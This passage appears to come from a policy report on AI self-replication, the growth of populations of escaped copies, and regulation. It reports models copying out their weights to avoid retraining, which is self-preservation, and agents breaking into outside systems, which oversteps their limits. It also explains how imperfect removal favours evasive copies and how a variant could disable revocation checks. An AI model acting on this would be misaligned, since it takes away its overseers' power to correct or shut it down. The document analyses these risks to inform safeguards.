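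Other tests have provoked similar behavior. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. They also cite Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a computer cluster. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Current models seem to copy themselves when a situation gives them a reason to, with little sign of a constant drive to do so.

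Anthropic disclosed four real incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These would count as self-replication only if a working copy of the model had ended up running on those systems, and none is known to have done so. The runs with Opus 4.5 show that an agent can control a computer completely and still fail to leave a working model on it.

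ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of each other, were translating the same software into different programming languages on one machine. Within four hours, they had written self-replicating malware to attack their rivals. The malware's self-replication does not mean that the models behind the agents copied themselves.

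The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million. Anthropic can run such searches because it keeps records of its own models' work, but nobody has such records for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer.

### When a population of copies grows

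A population of copies grows when it gains more working copies than it loses. Suppose that in each period defenders remove a share d of the copies, and each survivor then makes b new ones:

copies next period = copies now × (1 − d) × (1 + b)

If defenders remove a fraction d of the population each period, and each survivor then makes b copies on average, the population grows when (1 − d) × b is greater than d. If each survivor makes one copy per period, defenders must remove more than half of the population each period to shrink it. If only one survivor in ten makes a copy, removing a little over 9% is enough.

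Whether a lineage spreads depends heavily on the supply of targets. Each replication in the Palisade results took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. An agent that made one attempt an hour for ten days, with a 6% success rate, would leave about 14 copies before anyone noticed it. But this assumes that a suitable target is always available. If the agent found one only once in every hundred hours, it would leave 0.14 copies on average and its lineage would soon die out. To leave an average of one copy and break even, it would need to find a suitable target in about 7% of hours.

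Palisade has built a public simulator that projects how agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world as in its tests. The simulator is a poor guide to how fast a real population would grow, because the agents were given targets in the tests.

### How removal selects for evasion

Imperfect removal favors resistant copies, and defenders may not notice while it happens. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 running copies are easy to detect and the other 10 are evasive. In each period, defenders remove 60% of the detectable copies and 10% of the evasive ones, and every survivor makes one exact copy of itself. The number of detectable copies then falls by 20% each period (0.4 × 2 = 0.8), while the number of evasive copies grows by 80% (0.9 × 2 = 1.8).

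| Period | Detectable | Evasive | Total | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 792 | 18 | 810 | 2% |
| 2 | 634 | 32 | 666 | 5% |
| 3 | 507 | 58 | 565 | 10% |
| 4 | 406 | 105 | 510 | 21% |
| 5 | 324 | 189 | 513 | 37% |
| 6 | 260 | 340 | 600 | 57% |

By period six most copies are evasive, although no copy ever changed. Over the first four periods the total falls by almost half, so defenders who watched only the total would think they were winning. To see the problem early, they would need to track how long individual copies survive or what share of them each sweep finds. The real total would also be hard to know, because evasive copies are the ones defenders fail to count.

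The evasive copies take over only because defenders find them less often. If defenders removed 60% of both types, both would shrink at the same rate and the evasive share would stay at 1%. Identical frozen copies don't differ in how easily they are found, so selection can't favor any of them. Altered copies are more dangerous because an agent can write an evasive version even if none existed at the start.

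To be sure of ending the process, defenders would have to remove every copy. If a single evasive copy survived, its line would have about an 11% chance of dying out through bad luck, and otherwise would keep growing. The average size of such a line after 12 periods, including those that died out, would be more than 1,000 copies. Defenders would also have to deal with weights stored unused on a disk, since someone could restart them later.

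Limiting computing power keeps a population small without making its members any easier to find. If survivors could not find machines for new copies, about four detectable and five evasive copies would remain after six periods, and the population would still be shrinking. The evasive share would be the same 57%, because selection depends only on which copies survive. If there were room for 600 copies, the total would stop growing after period six, but the evasive share would keep rising.

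### Why escaped variants might stay marginal

Air and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for each copy. An agent that paid for its own hardware would have to earn that much while competing with legitimate agents, many of which run on better models. It would also have to get past the checks that websites use to keep out automated accounts. One reader of *Personality self-replicators* reported that these checks stopped almost every agent they had used. An agent that stole its computing power would avoid the bill but would have to keep the theft hidden.

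A large model is hard to copy unnoticed. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. One said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs. The most capable models would therefore be the least likely to spread, and skilled defenders would have the least trouble catching the ones that spread most easily.

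Boudry points to computer viruses, which have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that every processor belongs to someone who wants it for other purposes, and that an escaped AI training itself to improve would need to steal far more computing power than it could hide.

Advocates of stronger precautions have answers to most of this. Hardware is becoming less of a barrier, since Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests and needs only one GPU. Large transfers and new AI servers are also routine at many companies, so they are less distinctive warning signs. Guan and colleagues point out that past worms each attacked a fixed set of flaws, so defenders could stop them by repairing those flaws. That would not stop a worm that writes new attacks for each machine, though defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses first.

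A failed takeover can also do great damage. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. A patch for the flaw that both exploited had been available for months.

On present evidence, an escaped lineage would more likely resemble a persistent computer virus than a rival civilization. Hardware costs and defenders make rapid growth unlikely for models that need large GPUs, but they do less to prevent slow growth on unmonitored devices, where a small population can persist long enough to change. *Personality self-replicators* estimates the chance of serious harm from copied scaffolds in 2026 at below 20%, excluding scams that people start, and predicts that the threat will grow as open-weight models improve.

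### How escaped variants could cause serious harm

The most direct harm is competition for resources. Copies that need computing power and money can take them through fraud, theft or spam, as criminals already do, but more cheaply and on a larger scale. One reader of *Personality self-replicators* expects such agents to reproduce fast and soon fill every niche that can support them. The same reader is hopeful that most of them might support themselves through useful work, because honest trade makes up far more of the economy than crime.

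Whether variants that copy themselves without permission would steal computing power depends partly on how easy it is to steal. If stealing an hour of computing power takes less effort than earning one, agents that steal can make more copies than agents that don't. Better security and stricter checks by cloud companies make stealing harder, so they affect what kind of agent spreads as well as how many there are. According to one essay, even agents released to hunt down harmful ones would be at a disadvantage, because they would spend part of their resources on something other than reproducing.

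A second harm is that developers could no longer recall a model. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on its own servers. If a developer discovered a dangerous fault in a variant that had already spread, it could not repair or switch off the copies. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade told The Guardian that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" that had copied itself to thousands of computers, and that this point was approaching fast. Escaped agents would also weaken any later agreement between governments to slow AI development, because governments could enforce it against companies, which have offices and employees, but not against the agents.

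Developers already cannot recall open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy. Self-replication would add copies that nobody chose to run, so there might be no one to persuade, fine or order to stop.

Uncontrolled copying would also spread traits that developers had tried to remove. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time when Palisade first told it to break into a computer and copy itself. An otherwise identical variant that never refused would make about 2.6 times as many copies. Developers reward models for refusing harmful instructions, but refusing would lower the fitness of variants that copy themselves this way. Air and colleagues note that further training can remove this refusal behavior from open-weight models.

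Another reader of Boudry's essay makes a more comforting comparison with feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them because their ancestors were tame. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep much of their trained docility, especially if they still depended on people. But an agent that can edit its own instructions or weights might lose its caution in a single generation, whereas dogs lose inherited traits slowly. If that loss helped the agent's copies spread, nobody would be able to select against it.

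## Which rules could keep reproduction under control

Because escaped variants are so hard to recall, most proposed rules apply while a person can still stop the next variant from running. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose the strictest rule. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", because anything weaker will select for variants that escape it.

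The earlier examples of removal showed that imperfect control can still work, but only as long as no variant learns to get around it, and an agent that can redesign itself might well learn how.

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives a more detailed list. People would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself. Reviewers would check where adapters and merged models came from, and developers would routinely test for deception. The list also includes licensing, staged releases and audits.

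### Deciding which systems need the rules

These controls would be excessive for most software, so Rana and Singh want regulators to check a system for five properties that together make up an evolutionary loop. The table applies their test to the Darwin Gödel Machine and to an imaginary version whose agents have internet access and a cloud account.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | With internet access and a cloud account |
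|---|---|---|
| Starts copies on its own | Partly: a program starts each child without asking a person | Yes |
| Passes on changes | Yes: a child starts with its parent's code | Yes |
| Produces variation | Yes: agents edit their own code | Yes |
| Faces selection | Yes: benchmark scores affect who reproduces | Yes: scores, and success at staying online |
| Can act on the outside world | Very little: commands run in a sandbox | Yes |

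The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has three of the properties, as do most of the self-modifying systems researchers have built. Rana and Singh don't specify how many properties a system needs before the controls apply, and a simple count would treat a harmless experiment much like a dangerous one. The first and last rows separate the two versions best, because they show whether variants could reproduce without their operator. A regulator could require records from any system with the middle three properties and keep the strictest controls for systems with all five.

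### Creating variants

The rule that would apply earliest would require approval before an agent changes itself or starts a copy. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They didn't specify what people would have to approve. Zhang and colleagues approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, but nobody approved its 80 children one by one. If each review took half an hour, one person would need a working week to review 80 children and about two and a half years to review 10,000.

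The operator controls the computers, so it would have to enforce such a rule. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* recommends a human veto over self-modification and regular outside audits. It argues that the approval system must be physically and administratively beyond the agent's reach, because an agent can rewrite any safeguard in the code it can edit. Reviewers could still approve changes they don't understand. They might have spotted the edit that removed the markers from an agent's log, but a bias hidden in training data would be much harder to see.

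*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes a physical version of this control for robots that reproduce and evolve. A reproduction center with 3D printers and automated assembly would build all their offspring, and the robots could not reproduce without it. Its staff could limit how many robots it makes each day, test each one before it leaves, and use a "kill switch" to stop reproduction. They could also inspect a new robot's digital specification and delete it before the center built the robot.

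Eiben and colleagues expect that evolving robots might escape these controls in several ways:

| How control could fail | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Robots find a way to reproduce outside the center | Control the supply of an ingredient they need |
| Robots stop sharing data about what they do | Build in a recorder like those on aircraft |
| Descendants lose the values their ancestors had | Screen every new robot for those values |

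They also warn that people may grow fond of the robots. Big eyes or pleasant sounds might lead someone to give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or not use its kill switch. They offer no specific remedy. People get attached to software too, as the protests over GPT-4o show.

A robot needs motors, batteries and a body to reproduce, but an AI agent needs only a suitable computer, so its reproduction would be much harder to confine to one building.

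### Recording descent

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models (which score outputs during training) and deployment settings. For agent B in the first section's example, the record would name A as the parent and identify the edit that added the line editor. It should also list any other agents' records that A had read, because ideas can pass between lineages without any code being copied.

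Auditors could check these records if developers signed each variant. The developer would compute a short fingerprint from the variant's files and sign it with a secret key. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint, so an auditor could tell whether the running agent matches the record. Memory makes this difficult because it can change with every task. The developer must either sign the agent again each time its memory changes or leave memory out of the fingerprint, even though memory can make an agent less safe.

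Records can also help establish who is responsible. Eiben and colleagues adopt the principle that a robot's behavior should be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. They concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet this condition. A complete family tree could therefore identify the person who approved a variant without showing that this person could have foreseen what it did.

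Voluntary records may not last, because documentation on Hugging Face shrinks from parent models to their children. The website could require more documentation for uploads, but people could still share models elsewhere.

### Allotting computing power

Computing power is the closest thing AI agents have to the controlled ingredient in Eiben and colleagues' proposal. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own. Cloud companies could help enforce this by checking which person or company is behind each account. An operator could also give each lineage a budget that runs out unless a person renews it.

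The renewals would have to be frequent. In the earlier example of a slightly biased AI judge, a reviewer who checked the population after five generations would find that the favored lineage made up 73% of it, and could still correct the bias. After 20 generations, there would be almost no other lineages left to choose from.

Limits on one lineage can help another. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, other models received most of the computing power this freed up. Limits also can't stop an agent that steals computing power. Some national security proposals recommend that governments track high-end AI chips, but this would miss small models running on cheap household devices.

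### Releasing variants

Before release, Rana and Singh would require developers to run agents in sandboxes, have an independent party log high-risk tool use, and forbid agents to deploy themselves unsupervised. Developers would also have to choose in advance the tests for whether people can still stop the agent in unfamiliar situations. A regulator could enforce these rules by issuing licenses, or outside evaluators could check compliance. But evaluators may not be fully independent. Salvaggio describes METR, which assessed Anthropic's research, as having close ties to the industry it monitors.

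A test before release can only examine the version that exists at the time. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Such an agent may come to differ greatly from the version that passed the test, without anyone releasing a new version. The developer would have to repeat the tests after a set number of changes or a set period of use.

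### Recalling variants

Rana and Singh also want agent variants to be revocable. A computer could check an agent's signature against a list of withdrawn signatures and refuse to run the agent if it finds a match. With good lineage records, a developer could revoke a faulty variant and all its descendants.

Revocation works only on computers that check the list. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it with software that ignores the list, and a variant that has broken into a computer might disable the check. Revocation is therefore useful for removing a faulty variant from cooperative customers' computers, but much less useful against one that spreads without permission.

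### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train an AI model. Most of the duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment.

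The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, imposes similar duties. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate frontier models in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. This requirement resembles a license, but the office that receives the statement doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe.

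The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, and the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A more detailed voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model and names self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes.

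| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | 15 days for critical safety incidents | 72 hours for critical safety incidents | 5 days under the code if a model copies out its own weights |
| Assessments of internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | The same | Part of the assessment of models on the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

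Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the California penalty as $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

Both states count escaped weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the event meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. If a model copied itself to a stranger's computer and nobody was hurt, its developer might not have to report it. An early 2025 version of the RAISE bill from the New York State Senate would have covered an escape of weights without injury if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

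Even when an incident must be reported, the report may come late. A population of copies that doubled every three days would double by New York's 72-hour deadline and grow 32-fold by California's 15-day deadline. Both states require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

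### Where routine development ends

Every developer uses its existing tools to build better ones, so a rule on self-improvement needs a way to exclude routine work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* distinguishes the automation of AI research, in which people delegate more and more of the work to AI, from recursive self-improvement, which needs no human intervention. By this definition, a project with a single remaining human decision would not count as recursive self-improvement, even if AI did everything else. The institute also warns that partial automation could outpace risk assessment, so a safety rule that applied only after full automation would start too late.

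The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches RSI Initiative* notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The institute plans to develop risk thresholds and procedures for responding when a system crosses them. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson looks for a boundary partly in how a system is set up, asking which configurations need stronger safeguards.

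This approach has a practical advantage over measuring speed, because people can check a configuration before a run begins. For example, a company could treat a project as routine as long as people score the variants and control the computing power, and require stronger safeguards once AI systems do both.

Companies have mostly defined their thresholds by what AI can do:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a "High" threshold at the point where a model helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign would be achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.
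- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. It mainly calls for stronger security, since Google DeepMind is concerned that others could steal or misuse such a model.
- Anthropic's policy uses the early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration described earlier.

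Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped the promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It replaced the promise with plans for its own safety work, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. It still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

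SB 53 offers limited protection against such changes. It requires large developers to follow their published plans, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding. But a developer may weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What the rules do not reach

Existing rules only partly cover selection inside a company before release. California and New York will receive summaries of the risks from internal use, but companies do not need either state's approval for a run and do not have to disclose which variants they discarded. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may encourage candor, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the state responds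 to what it learns. The EU's rules cover risks during the development of a model for the European market, but they may not cover a model used only for a company's own research.

Changes to a scaffold fall largely outside the state laws, which count the computing power used to train or materially modify a model. An operator could run a million rounds of scaffold evolution with frozen weights without adding to that count. An operator that built its scaffold around another company's model would not be a frontier developer, so Weco AI's work on research agents, which used models from Anthropic and Google, would create no duties under either law. A frontier developer that changes its own model's scaffold can largely decide for itself whether this makes the model "substantially modified". The EU code comes closer to covering these changes, because signatories are expected to reassess a model when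 new tools materially change what it can do.

Most duties don't apply to open-weight descendants either. The original developer has to assess the model it releases, but someone who modifies it using little computing power doesn't count as a frontier developer under the state laws. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most of the descendants on Hugging Face would fall far below that threshold. Company frameworks don't bind people who modify models either, though a license can impose conditions.

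Lawmakers could close part of the gap by basing duties on Rana and Singh's five properties as well as on training costs. A small company whose agents could start copies of themselves on the open internet would then have duties even if it had never trained a model. But this would do little to stop anonymous users who ignore the law, so regulators would still depend on cloud companies and model-sharing websites.

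### Cost, competition and concentrated control

Strict rules could slow useful research. *Instrumental succession* recommends allowing AI to improve itself with people in the loop, and warns against unnecessary guardrails and technical blocks. This is a good argument against requiring human approval for each small edit in a sandbox, where a log and a spending limit would add little burden. It is less persuasive against a ban on agents that rent their own computers, because few useful applications need that ability.

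Competition makes it difficult for a company to keep any rule that puts it at a disadvantage. Müller and colleagues point to a trade-off between how useful a system is and how well people can control it, so a company that relaxes control may gain customers. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause illustrate this problem. A law that bound every competitor would remove much of the incentive to relax control, but a national law would not bind foreign developers. An international agreement could bind them too if its members could check one another's compliance. Scaffold evolution would be particularly hard to check because it needs no large training run that inspectors could detect.

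Müller and colleagues' proposal also raises the earlier worry about concentrated power, since whoever controls reproduction might favor variants that serve their own interests. *Instrumental succession* argues that governance has to cover the behavior of companies and states as well as AI systems.

One answer is to keep each copy under human control without giving a single body control over all of them. A release could require signatures from both the developer and an independent regulator, while either could order a temporary halt. A court could then decide whether the halt should continue. These rules would make it harder for one party to release a dangerous variant, but they would also make it easier to obstruct a safe one. The power to switch off an agent everywhere is especially easy to abuse, because a government could use it on agents its critics rely on as well as on dangerous ones.
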